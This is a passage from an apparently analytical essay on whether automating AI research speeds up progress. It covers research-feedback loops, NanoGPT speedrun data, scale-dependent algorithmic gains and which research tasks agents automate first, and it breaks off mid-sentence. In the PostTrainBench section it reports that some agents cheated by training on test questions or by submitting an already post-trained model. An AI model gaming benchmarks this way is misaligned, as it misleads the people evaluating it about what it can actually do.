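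Spillovers that run both ways reinforce each other, because part of each kernel gain comes back to kernel writing through better architectures. If each doubling in architecture also adds 0.2 doublings in kernels, then under equal growth kernels improve at 1.0 times the growth rate of effort, architecture improves at 2.0 times that rate, and the aggregate exponent is 1.46.

### Several research sectors in one loop

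*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which several research sectors contribute to one another's progress and higher output funds more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition using a matrix (a table of numbers) M, whose entry M_ij is the percentage by which the pace of progress in technology i rises when technology j improves by 1%. Progress accelerates without outside help if the dominant eigenvalue of M is above 1. If all the technologies improve together in one particular set of proportions, the pace of progress in each rises by the same multiple of its own improvement. That multiple is the dominant eigenvalue. When it is above 1, each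 technology's pace rises by a larger percentage than its level, so growth rates increase.

If two technologies each have an entry of 0.5 for their effect on themselves, either would slow down alone, because a 1% improvement raises its pace by only 0.5%. If a 1% improvement in each also raises the other's pace by 0.6%, the eigenvalue is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and the pair accelerates. When the two cross-effects are unequal, the square root of their product replaces the 0.6, so cross-effects of 0.9 and 0.4 also give 1.1. If one of them is zero, the eigenvalue stays at 0.5 however large the other is, so spillovers can sustain acceleration only when they form a closed loop.

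For this reason, a group of loops can accelerate even when none of them would do so alone. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* applies this idea to AI. It gives rough judgements, not estimates from data, of the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for building more chips. The chance for all three loops together is higher still.

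In the network model from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the condition for explosive growth depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each. If AI performs the same share of tasks everywhere, 13% is enough for explosive growth, and 8% is enough to double the growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production, because returns to hardware research have diminished much more slowly. In a simulation with software research fully automated and 5% of tasks automated elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

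The 13% figure is based on the assumption that abundant AI work can always make up for the tasks that only people can do, but Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks important. They also note that just above the threshold the explosion could take many decades.

Ord's objection that feedback takes time is stronger here, because loops that pass through chip factories take years. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without doing so. If progress is proportional to A · log A, for example, growth keeps accelerating, but A is finite at every date. Meeting the condition on M is therefore better evidence that progress would accelerate for a while than that it would reach a singularity on a particular date.

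The model's technology sectors include AI algorithms as a whole, not kernels or architectures separately, but the same reasoning carries over to activities. Let f_i be the share of work in activity i that AI performs, and suppose that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A while human staff and chips stay fixed. Leaving spillovers aside, and with AI and human work combining as in the network model, progress accelerates if

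Σ f_i · w_i · r_i > 1

In the original example, fully automating kernel writing contributes 0.18 to the exponent, and automating post-training as well brings the sum to 0.54. Automating architecture and post-training without kernels gives 0.96. Only automating all three, which gives 1.14, exceeds the threshold. If AI's share were the same in every activity, it would have to be at least 88% to reach the threshold. That is far above 13% because the example has no chip research and no output to reinvest.

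Once AI does all the research and divides its time in fixed proportions, effort grows equally fast in every activity, so 1.14 is the value that determines whether progress accelerates. A forecaster who measured 0.96 while kernel work was growing faster than other activities, and assumed it would still hold after full automation, would wrongly predict that progress would slow down.

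## Do different kinds of AI research have different returns?

The formula for the aggregate exponent needs an activity exponent for each kind of research, and nobody appears to have published one. Existing studies measure how much efficiency an activity gained over some period, but an exponent also depends on how fast effort in that activity grew, which outsiders rarely know.

Two research activities can produce different gains but have the same returns, if effort on them grew at different rates. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, compares two sources of progress in pre-training, the first large training run. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computing power needed for a given test score 12-fold, or 3.6 doublings of efficiency. Better model recipes, meaning the architecture, the optimizer and their settings, cut it 3.7-fold, or 1.9 doublings.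 If effort on data doubled four times and effort on recipes only twice, both activities have an exponent of about 0.9 (doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort). These effort figures are invented, but effort on data has certainly grown. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, has passed $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

### A contest to train a small model

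The NanoGPT speedrun provides the most detailed public data on gains by type of research. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model as fast as they can until it predicts web text as well as a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2. Each record-setting run comes with a description and usually its code, so anyone can see which change saved the time.

In April 2026 METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, used an AI model to help classify 77 training-speed records by the depth of the ideas behind them. Thirty-six contributors had cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes in under two years, a 31-fold speedup. Shallow ideas, such as changing a setting or upgrading a software library, and moderate ones, which take some expertise to adapt, together made training about 21 times faster. Because speedups multiply, deeper ideas accounted for the remaining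 factor of about 1.5.

Techniques that contributors imported directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Techniques that they substantially adapted made it a further 3.0 times faster, and their own inventions a further 1.6 times. These figures don't show that invention has low returns. One contributor cut training time by 30% mostly by switching to FlexAttention, a library that other people had spent a long time writing. An invention can also be worth more outside the speedrun than inside it. For example, developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, an optimizer that first appeared in the speedrun.

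Early records mostly came from changes to the architecture. Contributors then turned to attention, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another, and to dividing the work among chips. More recently, they have worked more on optimizers and kernels. The table compares the largest savings in each category, using the early record list in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) and the later one in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026).

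| Kind of change | Largest saving by one record in 2024 | Largest saving from February 2025 until the time reached 67.6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 32% | 5.3% |
| Attention | 30% | 3.7% |
| Optimizer | 21% | 1.8% |
| Kernels | no separate record | 3.4% |

The sorting is rough, because many records combine several changes. The largest late saving, 8.1%, came from a record that combined new kernels, smaller attention layers and less precise arithmetic, so the table leaves it out. Even a single change can belong to two categories. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a change that updates some of the model's weights only every other step. This changes how the optimizer works and halves how often the chips exchange those updates.

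Ten of the later records mention kernels. The first five saved an average of 1.7% of the training time, and the other five saved an average of 0.9%. That looks like diminishing returns, but the records that saved less time may have taken less work.

### What a 1% gain costs

A few months after the first study, METR (2026) estimated how many hours the records had taken. In interviews, two prolific contributors reported spending 142 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%. For the other records, an AI model estimated the hours from the code and discussions, and METR raised the model's estimates by 58% to match the interviews. From January 2025 to April 2026, a 1% gain took about 16 hours of work and cost about $2,500. The cost stayed level while the training time fell from about three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β of about zero.

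This is the closest thing to an exponent for a single activity, although the speedrun mixes several activities. A β of zero, taken literally, makes r infinite, because a team of fixed size would keep doubling the training speed at regular intervals.

The same data can give an r of about 0.5. By METR's estimates, the total value of the work since the contest began rose from $50,000 to $250,000 during this period (2.3 doublings), while training time fell by 57% (1.2 doublings of speed). This r is low because the count of effort starts in May 2024, even though contributors built on years of earlier research. Adding 10,000 hours of earlier work to both totals would raise r from 0.5 to 7. The speedrun is therefore weak evidence about r without a decision on how much earlier research to count.

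METR doubts that the effort needed for a 1% gain would stay level over a wider range, and it probably missed some of the work. One contributor reported about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion over a year, which is a lot compared with the 1,650 hours METR estimates for everyone's work on all the records. If such background work increased, the effort needed for a 1% gain rose in a way the estimates don't show.

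Imported ideas took about two hours per 1% gain, and invented ones took about eight times as long. After the first 20 records, the share of inventions rose from one in 20 to a third. A shift like this lowers measured returns even if importing and inventing are each as hard as before. This is a composition effect between sources of ideas rather than between activities. Part of the effect is an accounting error, because the two hours leave out the work of inventing the imported technique.

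In the autumn of 2026, two records broke the steady pattern. The first combined several changes and cut the training time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds. Herman Brunborg then reached 6.7 seconds by using the computer's idle CPUs to build a table of which words tend to follow which phrases. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This record made training six times faster, a larger speedup than all the other records since January 2025 combined. At 16 hours per 1%, a speedup of this size would have taken about 2,850 hours, well above METR's estimate for the entire contest up to April.

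The gain may be specific to the contest's measure. Some of the test text also appears in the table, including passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, and the hints let the model predict that text almost perfectly. Brunborg says most of the improvement comes from more ordinary text, but better prediction through a lookup table may not make a model better at reasoning or writing code.

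### The records credited to AI agents

Four of METR's 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human:

- Hiverge improved the way chips share the work and adjusted some of the model's internal connections, which saved 1.2%.
- Locus combined several operations into one kernel and saved 0.9%.
- Aster saved 0.5% by improving how kernels read and write memory.
- Station changed the training schedule and saved 1.3%. It also found that the program had been ignoring one of its own settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

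Together they saved just under 4%. METR rated none of the four as deep, but they resemble human contributions at the time, when an average record saved about 1.3%. Four examples are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. Agents have since gone further in a related optimizer contest. The best of 18 models closed 82% of the gap to the human record, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

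METR gives four cautions about evidence from the speedrun. An agent's training data may have included an idea that seems new. The record list omits failed attempts, so nobody knows how much effort a success took. A method that helps a model with 124 million parameters, or adjustable weights, may not help one a thousand times larger. And pre-training is only one part of AI research, so faster progress there may not speed up the rest.

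### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the gains from better algorithms depend heavily on the size of the model. The researchers removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed to predict text equally well. Most components improved efficiency less than twofold. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they did not test brings the total to about 76-fold. An earlier statistical study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

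The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grew with computing power in scaling experiments, explains much of the gap. Extrapolating that advantage to 2023 training budgets gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to the transformer contributes a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla scaling rule, under which developers with more computing power increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion, contributes a factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two innovations make up 88% of the total.

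At 2017 training budgets, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold. Larger training runs then doubled it twice, an increase that can be wrongly attributed to architecture research in historical estimates.

Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each word. If developers keep training larger models of this kind, efficiency relative to the LSTM rises by about 63% a year. Efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer does not rise at all, because Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* disputes that the advantage is constant, citing two studies in which it grows with scale, reaching 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other.

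These findings are a problem for research that relies on quick tests with small models. A change whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that some useful changes could even make small models worse. A company that screens ideas this way could collect many minor improvements and reject an idea as important as the transformer. If AI agents do most of their work on such tests, the research mix would shift away from the kinds of ideas that have mattered most.

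Some ideas found in small tests also work on larger models. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, used its October 2024 version to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on a reading test, at 2.5 times lower cost than an existing reproduction. By then, the speedrun's small model was training about 3.5 times faster than its own baseline, so roughly 70% of the gain, measured in doublings, carried over to the larger model. Jordan still expects some speedrun methods to fail on larger models, especially those that impose extra structure on the network.

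The 88% figure is an extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the training budgets of 2023 were several orders of magnitude larger than those in the experiments. Better settings for the LSTM might also have narrowed its gap with the transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling between the two architectures by 25% in each direction, the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain. Their importance is therefore fairly secure, but their exact share is uncertain.

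Forethought concludes that if the stock of chips were fixed, progress might be slower than in the past, because no new hardware would increase the gains from old discoveries. But it also concludes that today's much larger stock of chips may have made possible new kinds of improvement that researchers have barely explored. The historical record cannot show which effect is larger.

### Data, running costs and post-training

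The measured gains outside architecture are harder to compare, because each study uses its own measure of performance.

| Kind of progress | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| All innovations that Gundlach and colleagues counted, at 2023 training budgets | 3,360-fold, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Model recipes, in small models | 3.7-fold, 2019–2025 | 1.24-fold |
| Training data, in small models | 12-fold, 2019–2025 | 1.51-fold |
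| Running a finished model | no total | about 3-fold |
| Training models to reason before answering | about 10-fold | a single change |
| Scaffolding | no comparable estimate | no comparable estimate |

The figures for recipes and data come from the Dwarkesh Podcast study, which trained models on combinations of a recipe and a dataset from each year and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The two separate gains multiply to 44-fold, but the newest recipe with the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among the components they tested. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold. Multiplying separately measured gains therefore overestimates total progress. The overlap lowers the weights in the formula for the aggregate exponent. For data and recipes, each separately measured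 doubling was worth about 0.7 doublings of overall efficiency.

The importance of data may also be specific to small models. Poor text does more harm to a small model than to a large one, because a small model has less capacity to spare. Forethought cites research finding that filtering data helps less as computing power grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Gains from better architectures have grown with scale, so the relative importance of data and architecture could be quite different in a frontier model.

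*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* also estimates that better text itself gave only a two- to fourfold gain. It attributes the rest of the improvement to using the text better, for example by training on a larger dataset once instead of repeating a small one many times.

Running costs seem to have fallen faster than pre-training costs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of a given ability by about a factor of three each year. This suggests that recent exponents based on training efficiency may be too low for research that makes AI workers cheaper to run, unless effort on that research has also grown faster.

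Post-training has probably produced the largest recent gains, but estimates of their size are poor. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although these models cost more to run. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably produced the largest single gain of the last few years. It also suspects the method works much better in large models, but no published experiment measures how the benefit changes with compute.

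### Activities with a ceiling

A chip can carry out only so many operations per second, which limits what kernel writing can achieve. Suppose that a kernel runs at 50% of the chip's maximum, and that each doubling of cumulative effort closes half of the remaining gap. The kernel then reaches 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% of the maximum. These steps add 0.58, 0.22 and 0.10 doublings of efficiency, so the activity exponent falls by more than half each time. An analyst who fitted a single exponent to all three steps would get 0.30, but the next doubling of effort would add only 0.05 doublings of efficiency.

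In the earlier example with three activities, the aggregate exponent was 1.14 when effort grew equally fast in each. If kernels reach their ceiling, their contribution of 0.18 disappears and the aggregate falls to 0.96. This fall comes from a change in one activity's exponent, so it is not a composition effect. If the developer then stops increasing its kernel effort, the aggregate first rises to 1.20, because total effort grows more slowly. It then gradually falls back to 0.96 as kernels become a negligible share of total effort.

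The speedrun may show such a ceiling. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* separates changes that reduce the number of operations from changes that run the same operations faster. Faster execution contributed a factor of only about 1.1 to the speedup since 2024, probably because the contest's starting code already had efficient kernels. It contributed a factor of about 2.25 between 2019 and 2024, before the contest, though that estimate is very uncertain.

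The figure of 1.1 seems low given the work that went into execution. The ten records that mention kernels give a combined gain of 1.14-fold. A library upgrade and a switch to less precise numbers in 2024 gave another 1.15-fold, which brings the total to about 1.3. Either the estimated operation counts are off, or other changes reduced how fully the chips were used and cancelled part of the gain. In the second case, kernel writing has contributed more than the net figure shows, because it offsets losses that new architectures cause.

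A ceiling can also rise. Chips carry out more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit numbers, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic raises the ceiling on kernel speed. A new chip or architecture also needs new kernels, which may start well below their ceiling. The exponent for kernel writing could therefore fall for a while and recover after each such change.

The gains from data selection may also be limited. Most of the datasets in the Dwarkesh Podcast study are selections from the same collection of web pages, and developers can improve a fixed collection only so far. Developers might get around this limit by using text written by AI models, but the study did not test this.

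A falling exponent alone doesn't identify a ceiling, because progress also slows when researchers temporarily run out of ideas. A kernel developer can compare the actual speed with the chip's published maximum, but nobody knows the maximum for data or architecture. Most of the speedrun records in the months before Brunborg's saved 1% or less, as one would expect near a limit, but the next method cut the remaining time by 83%.

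## Which AI research activities are being automated first?

Whether a changing mix of research activities raises or lowers the returns to AI research depends partly on which activities AI automates first. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. A fuller version of this hypothesis is that AI first automates fast-feedback research, in which researchers can test a change quickly, with few resources and against a clear measure.

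There are two reasons to expect this. First, an agent with mediocre judgement can still make progress if it tries many changes and keeps the few that work. If one change in 35 helps, the agent finds an improvement about every three hours when each trial takes five minutes, but only about every five weeks when each trial takes a day. Second, developers can use an automatic score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so they can give a model far more practice at speeding up code than at choosing a research direction.

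The table gives rough judgements of how six research activities compare on the three conditions.

| Activity | Cost of a trial | Time to a result | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel writing | Low: often a single chip | Seconds to minutes | Clear: speed, with a check that the output is correct |
| Scaffolding | Low to moderate: running a finished model on test tasks | Minutes to hours | Fairly clear: share of tasks solved |
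| Optimizer research | Low for small models, very high for large ones | Minutes to weeks | Clear: how fast prediction improves |
| Post-training | Moderate to high | Hours to weeks | Clear for mathematics and code, unclear for style or judgement |
| Data work | Moderate to high: training a model on each dataset | Hours to weeks | Partly clear: test scores miss some effects |
| Architecture research | High: training runs at several sizes | Hours to weeks | Clear for one size, uncertain for larger ones |

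Most rows cover a wide range because the resources needed for a trial depend on the size of the model. An agent that works only with small models can get fast feedback on optimizer and architecture research, but it may reject ideas whose benefit grows with scale.

### Searches guided by a score

Some of the clearest early successes were in writing kernels. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models propose edits to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions are edited further. AlphaEvolve made a kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of that kernel could have shortened training by more than about 5%.

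Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in 2026, applies a similar loop to training a small language model. An agent edits the training program, trains the model for a few minutes, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. In about two days the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

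Only about 3% of the trials succeeded, which would be far too few if each trial were a frontier training run. Trying so many changes also turns up some that only appear to help. If 5% of useless changes looked helpful by chance, 700 trials would produce about 35 false successes, more than the number of changes the agent kept. The 11% figure is more trustworthy than the individual trials because Karpathy measured the combined gain afterwards, on a larger model than the one the agent tuned.

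TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul et al., January 2026) continues to train a model on the problem it is trying to solve, using its score as the reward. According to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), it improved on the best known results for five optimization problems. In one of these, a kernel-writing contest, its code ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier entries.

These successes had not visibly changed the pace of optimization as a whole by August 2026. METR collected the history of records for seven problems, including image recognition, file compression, computer chess and the NanoGPT speedrun. AI contributed to records in two of them, but none of the seven sped up the way mathematics and the discovery of software vulnerabilities did.

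That is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, since most of the seven problems have clear scores and fairly quick tests. But people had already worked on them for years, so the easy improvements may have been gone before agents arrived. One series, which tracks the theoretical limit on how quickly a computer can multiply large matrices, isn't fast-feedback research, because lowering that limit takes a proof. METR's review also came before the two large speedrun records of autumn 2026.

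PostTrainBench tests agents on post-training. Each agent gets a small language model that has had only its first training run, and has ten hours on one H100 chip to raise the model's score on one test. In results from March 2026, the best agent averaged 23%, compared with 51% for the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained. The developers had far more time and computing power, but they had to make their models good at many things, and agents with a single target sometimes beat them. One agent raised a Gemma model to 89% on a test of using software tools, while Google's own version scored 67%.

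Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a model someone else had already post-trained. A clear measure makes research easier to automate, but it also rewards an agent for anything that raises the score. The March results predate GPT-6 Astra, so they probably understate what agents can do now.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Unlike benchmarks, which cover problems that come with a score, OpenAI's internal data cover ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, sorted the output of the company's coding agents into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. The scheme comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026), which proposed a new way to track the automation of AI research.

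Agent use rose in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs also grew notably, while high-level planning remained a very small part of what agents wrote. With more technical help from agents, fewer researchers have come this year to the office hours that several teams set up for experiments that had gone wrong, and one team has stopped holding them.

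The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Agents probably contributed, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from automation.

In a November follow-up, OpenAI reported how often agents finished tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The gain on the longer tasks was almost as large in percentage points, and larger in proportion.

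Success also depends on the kind of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve finished models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

All of these figures depend partly on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Suppose that agents finish 60% of well-defined tasks and 10% of vague ones. If 26% of delegated tasks are well defined, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn to delegate better and that share rises to 72%, the success rate rises to 46% with no improvement in the agents. But researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks, which hides improvement. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating higher-level work more often,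 so the figures could either overstate or understate how much agents have improved.

The September success rates also left out tasks that OpenAI's AI classifier could not clearly judge as a success or failure. That makes sense for estimating a success rate, but it removes many of the tasks that would show how well agents do when success is hard to measure.

### Hours, tokens and dollars

Estimates of how quickly research effort is growing in each activity depend on how analysts count the work of agents. OpenAI's figures for overall use show much faster growth when that work is measured in dollars than in hours. In mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in the research organization. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Over the same two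 months, the median researcher's daily agent use nearly quadrupled, from just over $600 to $2,400 at list prices.

Agent effort grew by about 0.9 doublings measured in hours and about two measured in dollars. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other a median, but all else equal, the dollar figure would imply a returns exponent less than half as large as the one implied by the hours figure. EconoTimes lists several possible causes of the rise in spending, including more activity, a switch to more expensive models, and changes in how the models and their scaffolding behave.

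Neither unit measures useful work. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails still adds a full workday to the count, and monitoring a training run may take many hours in which nothing happens. If agent hours shift towards monitoring, the count could therefore overstate how much the research mix has changed.

### Anthropic's measure of AI-led work

Anthropic measures how much of the research and development work AI leads. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of three public measurements, alongside human oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. The Rundown AI reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

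Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Tasks are weighted by how long they would take a human, so a week-long project counts more than a quick fix. The ratings come partly from Claude itself, which could bias the 26% figure. A constant bias would matter less for the trend, since the share rose from under 1% in February.

The average doesn't show which activities Claude leads. In the earlier example with three activities, progress feeds on itself once the sum Σ f_i · w_i · r_i exceeds 1, where f_i is AI's share of the work in activity i. If AI did 26% of the work in every activity, the sum would be 0.26 × 1.14 ≈ 0.30. If it did 65% of architecture research and nothing else, it would still do 26% of all work, but the sum would be 0.39. If it did 65% of post-training instead, the sum would be 0.23. All three sums are far below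 1, even though they are too high because they count AI-led work as fully automated.

### Ideas and open-ended research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Most of the automation at OpenAI is in engineering, where results are usually easier to check than in research.

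Research tasks with a known answer have also been automated quickly. According to Anthropic, AI systems' success on a benchmark that asks them to reproduce published results rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a result can take many steps, but it is easy to check against the published one.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports less success on real tasks from the organization's own work. In a test published on November 17, 2026, none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, so a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good work on ordinary tasks.

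In OpenAI's November follow-up, staff criticized the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". When asked about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, staff said people had come up with them. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pre-training. The Rundown AI reported that one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

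The change between two closely related models suggests that ideas may not remain a human speciality for long. It also goes against the hypothesis, because full-size pre-training is among the slowest and most expensive research to test. But Codex may have found its insights through quick experiments with small models. If so, the hypothesis would need only a small amendment.

### When quick tests are not enough

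The success rate for code that serves models was 25%, far below the 79% for monitoring training runs. Yet serving code looks like a good candidate for early automation, because an engineer can run it within minutes and measure how many answers it produces per second, while training runs can last for months.

This may be partly because serving code has no single measure of success. A kernel has to return the right numbers quickly, but a serving system also has to handle many users at once, share memory among them and keep running when individual machines fail. Some faults appear only under heavy use. The code may also already be so well tuned that the remaining tasks are difficult for anyone.

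OpenAI's success rate measures how often an agent finishes a task without help, whereas searches like AlphaEvolve and autoresearch need only an occasional success that an automatic test can recognize. If each attempt had a 25% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 94% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because an agent that misunderstands a task tends to fail in the same way again. Still, a 25% success rate can be enough to automate work that has reliable tests that are easy to run. Even 79% may not be enough if nobody can tell which results are wrong.

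Monitoring doesn't fit the hypothesis well either. An agent that watches a training run isn't testing a change, so its success has little to do with how quickly a trial runs. It probably succeeds because the job is well defined and people already know which signs of trouble to look for.

How clear the goal is therefore explains the results better than the cost or speed of trials. It fits the high success rate for monitoring, the rapid progress in reproducing published results and the minimal use of agents for planning. Cheap, quick trials matter when an agent has to search for something new, as in kernel writing.

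This conclusion is tentative because clear goals also make automation easier to detect. Benchmark designers prefer tasks they can grade, and companies are more likely to publish a successful search than a failed one. Even METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* has this limitation. It found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but research with less clear goals may not have sped up as much. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

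### A shift between activities or a rise in all of them?

A composition effect requires effort to grow faster in some activities than in others. OpenAI's data show that agent use grew in every phase of research, by different amounts, but this does not show that effort moved from, for example, architecture research to kernel writing, because both activities include the phases of designing, building, running and analyzing.

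The difference can reverse the expected result, so that automation favours the activity with slower feedback. Suppose that a kernel writer spends 60% of working time on code similar to serving code and 10% on monitoring, while an architecture researcher, who gets slower feedback, spends 20% and 40%. These shares are invented. If agents take over 25% of the coding and 79% of the monitoring, they free 23% of the kernel writer's time and 37% of the architecture researcher's. If both spend that time on more of the same work and have enough computing power, output rises by about 30% in kernels and 58% in architecture.

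OpenAI has published data on one clear shift between research areas, toward safety and alignment. Contributions to that area, counted in workweeks, grew by 77% from January through September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any area it tracks. EconoTimes attributes the growth to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. A change in priorities therefore explains the growth better than automation does. The shift could still lower the measured returns exponent, because safety work adds to research effort but does little for algorithmic efficiency.

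Developers can reallocate computing power even faster. On August 7, OpenAI placed security restrictions on its Astra model. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, while that used for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total before the restrictions, and that the total fell by only about 2%. This was a shift between models rather than activities, but it suggests that a developer can redirect research resources within days when one kind of work becomes harder.

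Estimates of how much faster AI makes researchers don't show which activities are being automated first. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from METR's findings that AI may multiply the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten. Staff there informally report a factor of about 12. Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. If AI sped up all parts of the work equally, as in this comparison, research effort would rise without any change in the mix of activities.

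A survey of 101 people at OpenAI suggests a smaller effect. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents. If agents multiplied everyone's labour by ten, a team could lose 90% of its people and still do as much work as it did without agents. Losing 40% implies a multiplier of only about 1.7, which would also result if agents took over 40% of the work and left the rest unchanged. Respondents may have been reluctant to lose colleagues whose knowledge no agent could replace, and the two companies may differ.

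The survey also provides a rough check on how much computing power matters. The median respondent would give up 30% of the team's computing power for the same access. If research combines labour and computing power as Ho and Whitfill assumed, these answers imply a weight of about 0.59 for computing power, close to the 0.67 they used for OpenAI. Researchers whose agents save them time may therefore soon need more chips to test what the agents produce, especially in activities where each trial uses a lot of computing power.

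## What happens when agents can find only the easier improvements?

Counting an agent's workday like a person's assumes that agents can eventually find any improvement that people can. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) drops this assumption and compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples next to a person. The robot is cheap and fast, but it can't reach the top of the tree. It picks all the apples on the low branches, including ones the person missed, and then finds nothing more, however long it runs.

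By April 2026, when the model was published, searches such as AlphaEvolve and autoresearch had found real improvements in programs that people had already optimized. But researchers often described the agents' ideas as shallow, even when the gains were large. In AlgoTune, a benchmark of numerical programs, one of the largest speedups (142-fold) came from replacing plain Python code with calls to a standard library of fast matrix routines.

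### Reach and speed

In the model, a program has a fixed set of possible improvements. People can find all of them, but agents can find only a share q, called their reach. (Cunningham and Shetty write this share as λ, which is unrelated to the λ in the growth equation.) An improvement counts as easy if agents can find it, even if it would be hard for a person.

People and agents both search at random, so each extra dollar finds a constant fraction of the improvements that are still within the searcher's reach. Let h be the rate at which people find improvements and a the rate for agents, with x_H and x_A the amounts spent on each. Then

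improvements remaining = q · e^(−h·x_H − a·x_A) + (1 − q) · e^(−h·x_H)

The first term covers the easy improvements, which both agents and people can find, and the second covers the hard ones, which only people can find. Spending more on agents shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second.

Suppose that agents have a reach of 0.6 and search ten times as fast as people for the same money, with h = 1 and a = 10. After 0.1 units of spending, agents alone would leave 62% of the improvements unfound, and people alone would leave 90%. After one unit, people would leave 37% and agents would leave 40%, which is the share that agents cannot find at any level of spending.

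A developer with this choice should pay for agents first, because the first dollar spent on them finds q · a = 6 times as much as the first dollar spent on people. The advantage shrinks as the easy improvements run out. The two returns are equal when spending on agents reaches

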